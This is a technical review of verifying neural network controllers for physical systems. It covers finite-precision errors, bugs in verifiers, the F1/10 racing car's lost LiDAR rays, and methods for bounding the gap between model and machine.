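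Feedback also limits how far rounding errors accumulate. If rounding adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step of the earlier halving example, the total error never exceeds $\varepsilon + \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4 + \dots = 2\varepsilon$.

Rounding is more dangerous when a network chooses between separate options. The collision-avoidance networks that Bak and Tran studied give each advisory a score, and the best score determines the turn. If a left and a right turn have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse the choice. A verifier can cover this case by following both options wherever the scores are close.

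Rounding also matters in loops where small differences grow. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a small range that contains the true value. Enclosing one run of 1,000 steps took numbers with 163 binary digits, about three times as many as double precision has. Growth of 12% per step would be enough to require this precision, since $1.12^{1000}$ is about $2^{163}$. Some of that growth comes from the interval method's own overestimation (the wrapping effect) rather than real divergence, so the figure overstates how sensitive the system is.

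### Making the proof cover the arithmetic

The most general remedy is to treat the difference between the ideal and the deployed network as a disturbance. Let $u(x)$ be the command of the network in the proof and $\hat u(x)$ the command of the deployed program. If

$$|\hat u(x) - u(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every state $x$ that the proof covers, the verifier can analyse the plant under the command $u(x) + e$, where $e$ may take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ at each step. A proof that succeeds with this larger disturbance set also covers the deployed program.

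To save computing time, Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, replace a large network with a smaller one, compute a guaranteed bound on the difference between their outputs, and use that bound to obtain a reachable set for the original system. They apply the method to an adaptive cruise controller. The same reasoning works for a network converted to a number format with fewer digits.

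Developers can also choose the permitted error before they train the network. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a conventional controller that repeatedly optimises its plan and is designed to remain safe under any command error up to a set limit. The method certifies that a network's commands differ from this controller's by no more than that limit. If the certificate holds at every state along a run, the controller's safety and stability guarantees also apply to the network. When the analysis accounts for random disturbances, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

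*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) adds finite-precision errors to the logical method described earlier for cruise controllers, so that proofs covering unlimited time can account for them. It treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and an opponent introduces the errors. A proof has to show that the system stays safe whatever errors the opponent introduces within its limits.

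All of these methods need a reliable value for $\varepsilon$, which interval arithmetic can provide by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds hold for a deployed sum if the program always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard. For a small controller, fixing the order in the code is easier.

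Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order because it stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/4,096. Sums are then exact in any order, as long as no intermediate result exceeds the largest number the format can store. With that step, rounding to the nearest multiple changes a number by at most about 0.00012, whatever its size. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that reachability tools assume real numbers, although embedded processors often use fixed-point ones. Recent methods generate fixed-point code for a network with a guaranteed limit on the error.

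Digital control introduces numerical error by rounding values to finite precision and by dividing time into steps. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) accounts for both, so it also addresses the problem behind the TORA result.

In principle, developers could verify the code itself, which specifies the number formats and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested this approach on 912 C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight leading software verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

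These verifiers are therefore not ready to check a whole neural controller, though they may be useful for checking small parts, such as one activation function. Even if a proof about C code is correct, the compiled program may produce different results, because some settings let the compiler reorder floating-point operations.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can be sound in theory and still report false proofs because of a programming error. Such errors are hard to detect. If no other tool can prove or refute the property, there is no answer to check the result against.

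*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 26 networks trained to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance. It includes 206 of these counterexamples, all of which escaped strong automated searches. Each one disproves a property of a network, so any tool that claims to prove that property must have a bug.

Three well-established verifiers reported false proofs. On one network, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties in one of their two modes. These two tools later took first and second place in the 2025 competition for verifying networks alone. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither supports the transformer networks on which the 2023 version made most of its errors.

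The errors of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling layers correctly only for certain settings and gave no warning for others. Its developers have fixed the bug. Tools that share code can share bugs, so agreement between them is weak evidence. The closed-loop tools CROWN-Reach and CLIPPER also use auto_LiRPA. Average pooling is common in image networks but absent from the competition's small controllers, so this bug is unlikely to have affected their verdicts.

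In the yearly competition for open-loop verifiers, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool would still gain points on average by answering whenever its answer had more than a 94% chance of being correct, which is far too low a standard for a safety proof. The correct answer is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

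In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of transformer networks, and no participant could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external optimisation program.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate removes the need to trust the verifier. It records the verifier's proof in enough detail for a second, much simpler program to check every step. If the verifier reports a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the counterexample. A proof that no violation exists needs a longer record than a counterexample.

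For a ReLU network, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, each of which fixes every neuron as on or off. Each case is then a list of linear inequalities that the verifier must show cannot all be true. Suppose a violation requires an output $y \ge 2$, while the network's equations and input limits give $y \le x + 0.5$ and $x \le 1$. Adding the last two inequalities gives $y \le 1.5$, which contradicts the first. The certificate lists the multiplier to apply to each inequality before adding them. Here each multiplier is 1. Finding the multipliers may take hours in a large problem, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions. The program also has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

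Certificates are still limited in scope. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers are tied to one particular base verifier, so they cannot check most other tools. Their certificates also cover only the network itself. For a closed loop, the certificate would have to include an enclosure of the plant's motion over every control period, and the checker would have to confirm each enclosure. Sasaki and colleagues mention no certificates in their descriptions of the four competing tools.

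Until certificates are available, the best substitute is a second proof from a tool with separate code. For example, CORA and CROWN-Reach use different set representations and reached the same verdict on the quadrotor. Comparing the computed sets also helps, and such a comparison revealed that the results of RINO and Verisig 2.0 were incompatible. A certificate or a second proof still applies only to the analysed model, including its assumptions about timing and arithmetic.

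### What has to match the deployed build

A proof applies to the deployed program only if the two agree on these points, or if the proof allows for the difference:

| Part of the controller | What the proof assumes | How the build can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | particular stored values | conversion to fewer digits, or later retraining |
| Input and output processing | fixed scaling, offsets and command limits | a missing offset, other units or a different limit |
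| Arithmetic | real numbers, or a given precision and order | another compiler setting, library or processor |
| Timing | a control period, a delay and a held command | slower computation, missed deadlines or faster sampling |

Input and output processing is easy to overlook because it often lies outside the network file. In the wheeled vehicle benchmark, the program has to subtract 20 from each network output to get the command. The designers of the docking controller trained it with a smooth limit on its commands instead of a hard cut-off. If a programmer restored the hard cut-off, the program would run a controller that nobody had analysed.

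Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, the usual format for exchanging neural networks, leaves out some implementation details that a proof about the program would need. Developers should therefore store the compiler settings, library versions and processor type with the proof.

They can also run the analysed network and the deployed program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Akinwande and colleagues did this when they converted networks for immrax, and the outputs agreed to within 0.0001. Such a comparison quickly exposes a missing offset or a wrong unit. It doesn't establish the bound $\varepsilon$, because the largest difference may occur at an input nobody tried.

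## What happened when verified controllers drove a real car?

A car can crash even when its controller computes exactly what the proof assumes, because its sensors may deliver readings that the model rules out. This happened to a small racing car at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained twelve neural networks to steer the car round the corner of a hallway, tried to prove each network safe, and then let each drive the real car 20 times. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, but in only 76 of 120 with those surfaces exposed.

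### The modelled car

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in 1,081 directions. Ten times a second, the network receives some of these distances and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side, while the throttle stays constant.

For the car's motion, Ivanov and colleagues used a bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. With the values they identified for this car, the equations are

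$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{0.45}\tan\delta.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position in metres, $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading and $\delta$ the steering angle. The speed approaches 2.4 m/s. The model ignores sideways slip, but this omission made no significant difference to its predictions.

A second model predicts the LiDAR readings. If a wall is $d$ metres away and a ray points at an angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular to that wall, the reading is $d/\cos\varphi$. If the ray meets nothing within 5 m, the reading is 5 m. The model assumes that every ray returns the exact distance to the wall it hits.

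Verification is hard even with ideal readings. With a wall 0.75 m away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a ray 80 degrees from the perpendicular by 47 cm, but changes the reading of a perpendicular ray by only 0.1 mm. A small uncertainty in heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty in some of the network's inputs. Near the corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both cases.

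### The proofs

The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway. In those 7 seconds the car reaches top speed, turns right and gets to about the middle of the next hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues trained six networks with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, three with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three with two of 128. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), one network chooses the steering angle while a second, the critic, learns to predict how much reward each choice will bring. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) uses two critics, which makes training more stable. The reward penalized sharp steering outside the turns, because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

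They chose the verifier Verisig because they could not express the LiDAR model in the other tools. Verisig turns the network into differential equations, so that a tool for physical systems can analyse it together with the car. For a tanh neuron with input $z$, the function $g(t) = \tanh(tz)$ starts at 0, obeys

$$\dot g = z\,(1 - g^2),$$

and equals the neuron's output at $t = 1$.

To limit over-approximation, the researchers cut the starting strip into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm. If the proof failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. A typical piece took more than an hour, so the proof for one of the smaller TD3 networks needed about 53 hours of computation for 7 seconds of driving. About a tenth of the time went to the network, and the rest went to the models of the car and the LiDAR.

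Verisig proved seven of the twelve controllers safe. The other five remained unverified because the analysis did not finish for four DDPG controllers and the software crashed on one TD3 controller.

All twelve controllers used only 21 of the 1,081 rays. Verisig nearly verified one more network, which used 41 rays, but 2 of the 100 pieces of the proof had not finished after 24 hours. It failed on a larger 41-ray network and on both 61-ray networks. The controllers read the same 21 rays on the real car as in the model, so leaving out the other rays did not create a mismatch between the two.

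### The real runs

In the conference version of the paper, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) reported three more proofs and changed one test result. The table combines the two versions. Each controller made ten runs in each setting.

| Controller | Proof in 2019 version | Proof in 2020 version | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | yes | yes | 9 | 0 |
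| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | yes | yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | no | no | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | no | yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | no | yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | no | no | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | yes | yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | yes | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | yes | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | yes | yes | 9 | 9 |
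| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | yes | yes | 9 | 9 (5 in 2020 version) |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | no | yes | 9 | 9 |

A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, whereas the proved property required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. Some of the safe runs may therefore have violated that property.

None of the crashes shows that a proof was wrong, because the real LiDAR did not behave like the ideal one in the model.

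### Did verification predict which controllers were safe?

With the surfaces covered, verified controllers were safe about as often as unverified ones. In the 2019 version of the paper, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). In the 2020 version, verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs (90%) and unverified ones in 19 of 20 (95%). These results don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the same runs, that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". The runs do show that controllers trained on the ideal model usually work when the real sensor behaves like the model, whether or not Verisig found a proof.

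With the surfaces exposed, the verified controllers appear to do better overall, but the advantage disappears when the two training algorithms are separated:

| Safe runs, exposed | Verified, 2019 version | Unverified, 2019 version | Verified, 2020 version | Unverified, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3 | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 | 50 of 60 | no controllers |
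| All | 47 of 70 | 29 of 50 | 64 of 100 | 8 of 20 |

In the 2019 version, verified DDPG controllers did much worse than unverified ones (10% against 50%), and TD3 controllers did equally well whether or not they were verified. Verified controllers did better overall only because most of them were trained with TD3, an example of Simpson's paradox. In the 2020 version, every TD3 controller was verified, so only the DDPG controllers allow a comparison. The verified ones were safe in 35% of runs and the unverified ones in 40%.

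The training algorithm predicted the results far better than the proofs did. The 2019 version reports that, with exposed surfaces, TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. With covered surfaces, TD3 controllers were safe in 55 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 54 of 60.

Ivanov and colleagues also suggested that needing smaller pieces to verify a network with Verisig is a warning sign that the network may be more sensitive to its inputs. This is plausible, because a network that reacts strongly to small changes makes the computed set grow quickly. In the 2019 version, the two controllers that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in only 2 of 20 exposed runs, while those verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50.

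But the first two controllers used DDPG and the others used TD3, so the training algorithm could explain the whole difference. The 2020 version also weakens the pattern. It lists DDPG controller no. 2 with 64 neurons as verified with the largest pieces, yet that controller was safe in only 2 of 10 exposed runs. A lost ray can also make a reading jump from 1 m to 5 m, and a network that responds smoothly to small errors can still steer badly after such a large one.

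TD3 may produce smoother networks, which would be easier to verify and less affected by lost rays. In that case, ease of verification would be some evidence of robustness. Twelve controllers are too few to test this. Ten runs are also too few to estimate any one controller's success rate precisely, because 9 safe runs out of 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 99.7%. The 120 runs in each setting are less informative than 120 independent trials, because each controller faced the same corner and reflective surfaces ten times.

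### Lost laser rays

When a laser ray strikes a reflective surface, it can bounce away instead of returning to the scanner. The LiDAR then registers no obstacle in that direction. In the exposed hallway, several rays failed at once near the corner, where the network determines when the car turns. Covering the surfaces did not remove every fault, and lost rays still caused crashes.

The car has little time to recover from a wrong decision. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which later reused the recordings, gives the hallway's width as 1.5 m. At full steering, the bicycle model has a turning radius of 1.7 m. If the car drives down the middle and holds full steering through the turn, it must start turning within a stretch of about half a metre to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. At top speed, it crosses that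 stretch in little more than two control periods.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five randomly chosen rays around the turn. The four controllers they simulated stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, with the surfaces exposed, the same four stayed safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs. The two rankings are nearly the same, which is good evidence that lost rays caused most of the crashes.

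The bicycle model probably mattered less, because the same car and controllers were safe in 91% of runs when most reflective surfaces were covered. The LiDAR model was also fairly accurate for rays that returned. In a check with a stationary car, reported in the 2020 version, more than 90% of these rays came within 5 cm of the prediction, but the proofs assume exact readings.

Ivanov and colleagues knew the cause but could not train a network that handled lost rays, even when they varied the starting conditions and added measurement noise during training. They suggested that a network with memory might do better.

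In *End-to-End Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Mammadov (2023) later trained a network that takes several successive observations as input. It was trained on about 500 simulated tracks with random obstacles, sensor noise and delays. The network was not verified, but it drove a real car of the same type around most of an unfamiliar track. Its steering sometimes oscillated, and it usually crashed where the scans left the direction of the track unclear. Mammadov gives no count of runs or crashes, so the result can't be compared with the earlier ones.

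### Adding sensor faults to the model

Some follow-up work made the proofs faster or more general but kept the car in simulation. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced Verisig's differential equations for neurons with Taylor models. For one of the F1/10 controllers, each piece of the starting strip then took less than an hour to verify, down from more than a day for some pieces. The LiDAR model was still the ideal one, so this proof would not have prevented the crashes either.

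Ivanov and other co-authors also verified a simulated car on any track made of five kinds of segment, in any order. The method finds conditions under which the car can safely enter each segment, and proves that the car leaves in a state that is safe for entering the next one.

Waite and colleagues modeled the lost rays directly. They used recordings of 115 runs of the real car, which contained only LiDAR data, so they had to estimate the car's position in each scan. They then trained a neural network classifier to predict which of the 21 rays will be lost, given the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan. The model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others at their ideal values.

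They chose a classifier because a network trained to generate the readings directly would also produce values between the true distance and the maximum range, since a network's output changes continuously with its input. Such values do not occur when a ray is lost, and they would make verification harder.

Waite and colleagues then added a denoiser, a second network meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the controller. For one TD3 controller with this denoiser, they proved that the car makes the turn safely despite the modelled faults. The proof had 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or 2.8 years of computation if run one after another.

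The proof assumes that the classifier predicts exactly which rays will be lost at every position, which there is reason to doubt. Waite and colleagues had too little data to set any aside for testing, so they compared simulated crash rates with real ones. For the classifier used in the proof, many of the rates are close, but DDPG controller no. 2 with 128 neurons was safe in 88% of simulated runs and only 40% of real ones. TD3 controller no. 2 with 128 neurons was safe in 98% of simulated runs, which they compare with the 9 safe runs out of 10 on the real car reported in the 2019 version, but the 2020 version reports 5 out of 10. They also write that Ivanov's team had verified all twelve controllers, but neither version's table supports this. They left testing the denoiser on a real car to future work.

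In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) avoided modeling individual rays. A neural network and a filter estimate the car's heading and its distance from a reference path, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right. The verifier needs only a bound on the error in those estimates.

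To find out, they generated 4,000 runs and divided the hallway into regions, because the errors are largest near the corner. For each region, they took the largest error from each run and chose a bound that nearly all of these errors stayed within. In one of their best results, the total failure probability across nine regions is 5%. If that probability is split equally and a region has 1,000 runs, the bound is the 996th smallest error. Verisig then adds errors of this size to the disturbance set.

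Geng and colleagues prove, with 95% confidence, that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls over 5 seconds. In 2,000 separate test runs, the perception errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time. The guarantee assumes that future runs have the same distribution of starting positions and perception errors as the runs used to set the bounds. A newly installed glass door would violate that assumption. They report no runs on a real car.

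### Cameras

A LiDAR reading follows from simple geometry, but no short formula gives the picture a camera takes from a given position. Some researchers therefore train a network to generate the pictures and verify it together with the controller. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft following a taxiway centreline. Their camera-based controller needs 128 pixel values as input, whereas a controller that knows the aircraft's state needs only its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error.

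The generator restricts the proof to plausible pictures. Proving safety for every combination of 128 pixel values would be hopeless, because most combinations look nothing like a runway. The generator takes the two state variables and two other numbers that represent everything else that can change the picture. Connecting it to the controller forms a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

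*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a later study of the same aircraft, lists the simplifications that made the first proof possible. Katz and colleagues reduced 200-by-360-pixel colour images to 8-by-16 grey ones, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced their first image generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. Reducing the images causes no mismatch if the aircraft's software does the same, but using a generator always causes one.

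The proof assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera might take at a given position. But with four inputs, the generator can reach a set of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, so a real photograph will almost never match a generated picture exactly. To apply the proof to a real aircraft, one must also assume that the controller gives nearly the same command for a photograph as for the closest generated picture. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on simulated images, according to Waite and colleagues, so the simulator's realism matters too. The emergency braking system on which Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER also uses a generator, and proofs about it need the same assumptions.

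Waite and colleagues tested how much error such a generator can introduce. They used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and trained networks to generate its images at different levels of contrast and blur. In 2,000 test runs, position estimates from generated and original images differed by at most 0.09, or 5% of the track's length. They judged the generated images accurate enough for a meaningful proof and verified the car over all the contrast and blur levels. The proof doesn't account for the difference of up to 0.09.

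### Verified controllers on other robots

Several hardware tests from 2026 involve some form of verification, but most verified less than the whole closed loop. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues trained a network to drive a wheeled robot among obstacles using LiDAR. At each state along a run, they computed a guaranteed range for the network's commands, assuming every input was within 0.01 of its true value. They then tried nine commands from that range in a simple motion model and counted the state as safe if none caused a collision before the next decision.

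In simulation, 99.1% of states were safe by this measure and 1.7% of runs ended in a collision. In 500 trials with a real Clearpath Jackal robot, 99.2% of states were safe, but the collision rate rose to 8.0%. He et al. interpret the similar shares of safe states as evidence that the controller "maintains verified safety margins". But the higher collision rate suggests that the measure missed what went wrong on the real robot. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of states were classified as safe.

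The measure covers only one control period ahead, and averaging over states hides a few fatal moments among many harmless ones. It also leaves out actuation delay, which He and colleagues list as one of the difficulties of the real robot. They state that their check does not prove closed-loop safety.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a safety shield, a component that steps in when a command might be unsafe. An offline analysis certified 77.1% of the input domain for the system's safety module. In 18 indoor runs on a Hello Robot Stretch 2, the shielded system had no collisions. Without the shield, 27.8% of runs ended in a collision, which corresponds to 5 of 18. The shield did not lower the success rate, which was 61.1% with and without it.

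The shield had no collisions in 18 runs, but by the bound given earlier for tests without failures, its true collision rate could be as high as 15%. The guarantee also requires properly calibrated safety sensors. A reflective wall could make such a shield fail, as it did the racing car's controllers, unless the sensors can detect a lost ray.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports tests of verified controllers on a real cart-pole and quadrotor. On the cart-pole, one controller oscillated persistently when it acted 50 times a second, and more strongly at 100 times a second. It used a neural network to correct a conventional model-based controller, and the paper attributes this design's weakness to the conventional part, which had not been adapted to the real machine. Small networks trained without a conventional controller transferred better to hardware.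 The tests included no unverified controllers, so they can't show whether verified ones perform better.

Curcio and colleagues offer some evidence on that question from tests of their controllers on physical systems, both under normal conditions and after severe changes to the dynamics. They found that the controllers consistently outperformed established alternatives. They also report that a controller's quality can be judged before deployment by the size of the region over which it passes statistical verification. This resembles the F1/10 study's suggestion about sensitivity, but it relies on sampled runs instead of on how difficult verification was, so over-approximation can't distort it.

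In the hardware experiments of *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, a robot uses reachable sets to plan while it moves. The plant model is a neural network, so the sets cover the real robot only if the assumed uncertainty includes that network's errors.

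## Can the difference between model and machine be bounded or monitored?

A proof about a model holds for a machine only if the model allows for everything the machine does. The racing car's model left out lost laser rays, so its proofs did not cover them. Engineers can measure a model's error before deployment and add it to the disturbance set. They can also check the model's predictions while the machine runs, and switch to a safer controller when the predictions fail.

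### Simulation-gap functions

Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state that the model predicts from state $x$ under command $u$, and let $\hat f(x,u)$ be the next state that actually occurs. A simulation-gap function $g(x,u)$ limits the difference for every state and command:

$$|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)| \le g(x,u).$$

A verifier can then analyse the enlarged model

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le g(x_k,u_k).$$

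A proof for the enlarged model also covers the real system, because the real next state is always among those the model allows. If there are several state variables, each has its own limit.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, estimate $g$ from pairs of transitions. They start the model and a detailed simulator in the same state, give both the same command and record the difference after one time step. They then choose a family of functions and find the lowest one that lies above every recorded difference. Call it $g_0$. Suppose every state lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a sample, the true difference changes by at most $L_1$ per unit of distance, and $g_0$ changes by at most $L_2$. Moving from a sample to a nearby state can then raise the difference by $L_1\varepsilon$ and lower $g_0$ by $L_2\varepsilon$, so a valid bound is

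$$g(x,u) = g_0(x,u) + (L_1 + L_2)\,\varepsilon.$$

For a simulated pendulum, the largest allowances were:

| Largest distance to a sample | Angle (rad) | Angular velocity (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0110 | 0.0172 | 0.203 |
| 0.0056 | 0.0076 | 0.066 |
| 0.0022 | 0.0048 | 0.056 |

Denser samples tighten the bound, but the closest spacing on a square grid needs about a million pairs, even though the pendulum has only two state variables and 25 possible commands. A simulator can produce that many pairs, but nobody could put a real machine into so many exact starting states.

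In the simulator, the controller that Sangeerth and colleagues designed for the model alone let the pendulum leave the permitted range of angles. The controller they designed with the allowance for error kept it in range, though from a smaller set of starting states. This is a good test result, but the published numbers do not support a worst-case guarantee. In the model, the angle changes by at most 0.0025 rad per step (0.5 rad/s for 0.005 s), and the allowance is larger than that on all three grids. If an error as large as the allowance pushed the angle the same way at every step, no controller could keep the pendulum in range. Either the design used a smaller allowance or the published figures contain a mistake.

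A badly chosen family of functions makes the bound loose, so *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* uses a neural network for $g_0$. For a simulated robot that can drive in any direction, the network's largest value for one coordinate was 0.11 m per step. The term that covers the space between samples added about 0.2 m, because the network's output could change by up to 10 per unit of distance. Collecting the data and solving the optimisation problem took about a day and a half for two state variables.

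Both methods assume that the same state and command always lead to the same result. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tried the 2024 method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a simulator with random effects. From one starting state, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. They then repeated each sampled transition 1,000 times, bounded the difference between the model and the average result, and used that bound to design a new controller. With this controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state.

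The new guarantee covers only the average path. If half the runs hit a wall on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path runs safely down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues state a 95.95% probability that their bound holds, but their own formula gives only about 57% for the variances, tolerances and sample size they list. The collision-free test is better evidence, and it puts the collision probability from that one starting state at no more than about 0.3%.

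None of these studies used measurements from a real machine. They treat a detailed simulator as reality and estimate the Lipschitz constants from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee fails if the simulator is wrong or an estimate is too low. Some faults, such as the racing car's lost laser rays, have no Lipschitz constant, because the reading can jump even when the car moves an arbitrarily small distance.

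### Reachset conformance

Engineers can also record the real system's outputs and enlarge the model's set of possible outputs until it contains all the recorded ones. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every allowed sequence of commands and at every time step, its reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. Nobody can compute a real system's reachable set, so engineers use measurements instead. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) treats this as an optimisation problem and finds the model parameters that give the smallest reachable sets containing every measured output.

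For example, suppose a one-variable model is $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ allows for model error, and the machine moves from 1 to 0.93, from 2 to 1.76 and from −1 to −0.88. Without $w_k$, the model predicts 0.90, 1.80 and −0.90, so the errors are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.02. The smallest bound on $|w_k|$ that covers all three transitions is 0.04.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) address larger systems in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. They choose the directions in which the model may err and use a linear program to find the smallest scale for each, leaving the physical equations unchanged. If the equations are nonlinear, they use a linear approximation and enlarge the uncertainty further to account for the approximation error.

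Even if a plant model is reachset-conformant, a guarantee proved with it can fail on the machine once a controller closes the loop. Suppose a machine's first output is $y_1 = w$ and its second is $y_2 = -w + u$, where $w$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The model has the same first output but $y_2 = w + u$. For any fixed command $u$, the machine and the model have the same range of outputs at both steps, so the model is reachset-conformant. Now suppose a controller sets $u = -y_1$. In the model, $y_2$ is always 0, but on the machine it equals $-2w$ and can reach 2. A correct proof that $y_2$ stays below 1 in the model would therefore not hold for the machine.

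A stricter relation, trace conformance, prevents this. It requires the model to reproduce each measured sequence of outputs as a whole, which the model in the example cannot do. In Lützow and colleagues' tests on a simulated quadrotor, the trace-conformant model reproduced 97% of unseen runs, while the reachset-conformant model reproduced none. The trace-conformant model's sets were only about 1% wider.

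*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) states that reachset conformance is preserved when engineers connect subsystems, including in feedback loops. In the example above, this holds only if the analysis treats the command as independent of the output. The computed range of $y_2$ is then −2 to 2, which contains the machine's behaviour, but the analysis again loses the dependence described earlier. For a neural controller, a trace-conformant plant model is the safer choice.

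### What a number of samples guarantees

Recordings can't cover everything a machine might do, but they can support a statement about probability. Suppose an engineer records $N$ independent errors and uses the largest as the bound. By the same reasoning as for tests without failures, the bound covers at least a fraction $1-e$ of future errors with confidence

$$1 - (1-e)^N.$$

| Share of errors covered | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
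|---|---|
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, applied this to real hardware. They took 600 samples on the Robotarium, a laboratory with small wheeled robots, and 100 on a four-legged walking robot. For both, the model was a simple vehicle that drives forwards or backwards and turns. Before each sample, they sent the robot to a random place and gave it a random command, to make the samples nearly independent. They then tested controllers in simulation with random errors up to the measured size, and ran the ones that passed on the real robots. All 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the walking robot succeeded. By the formula for clean tests, the true failure probabilities could still be as high as 7% and 26%.

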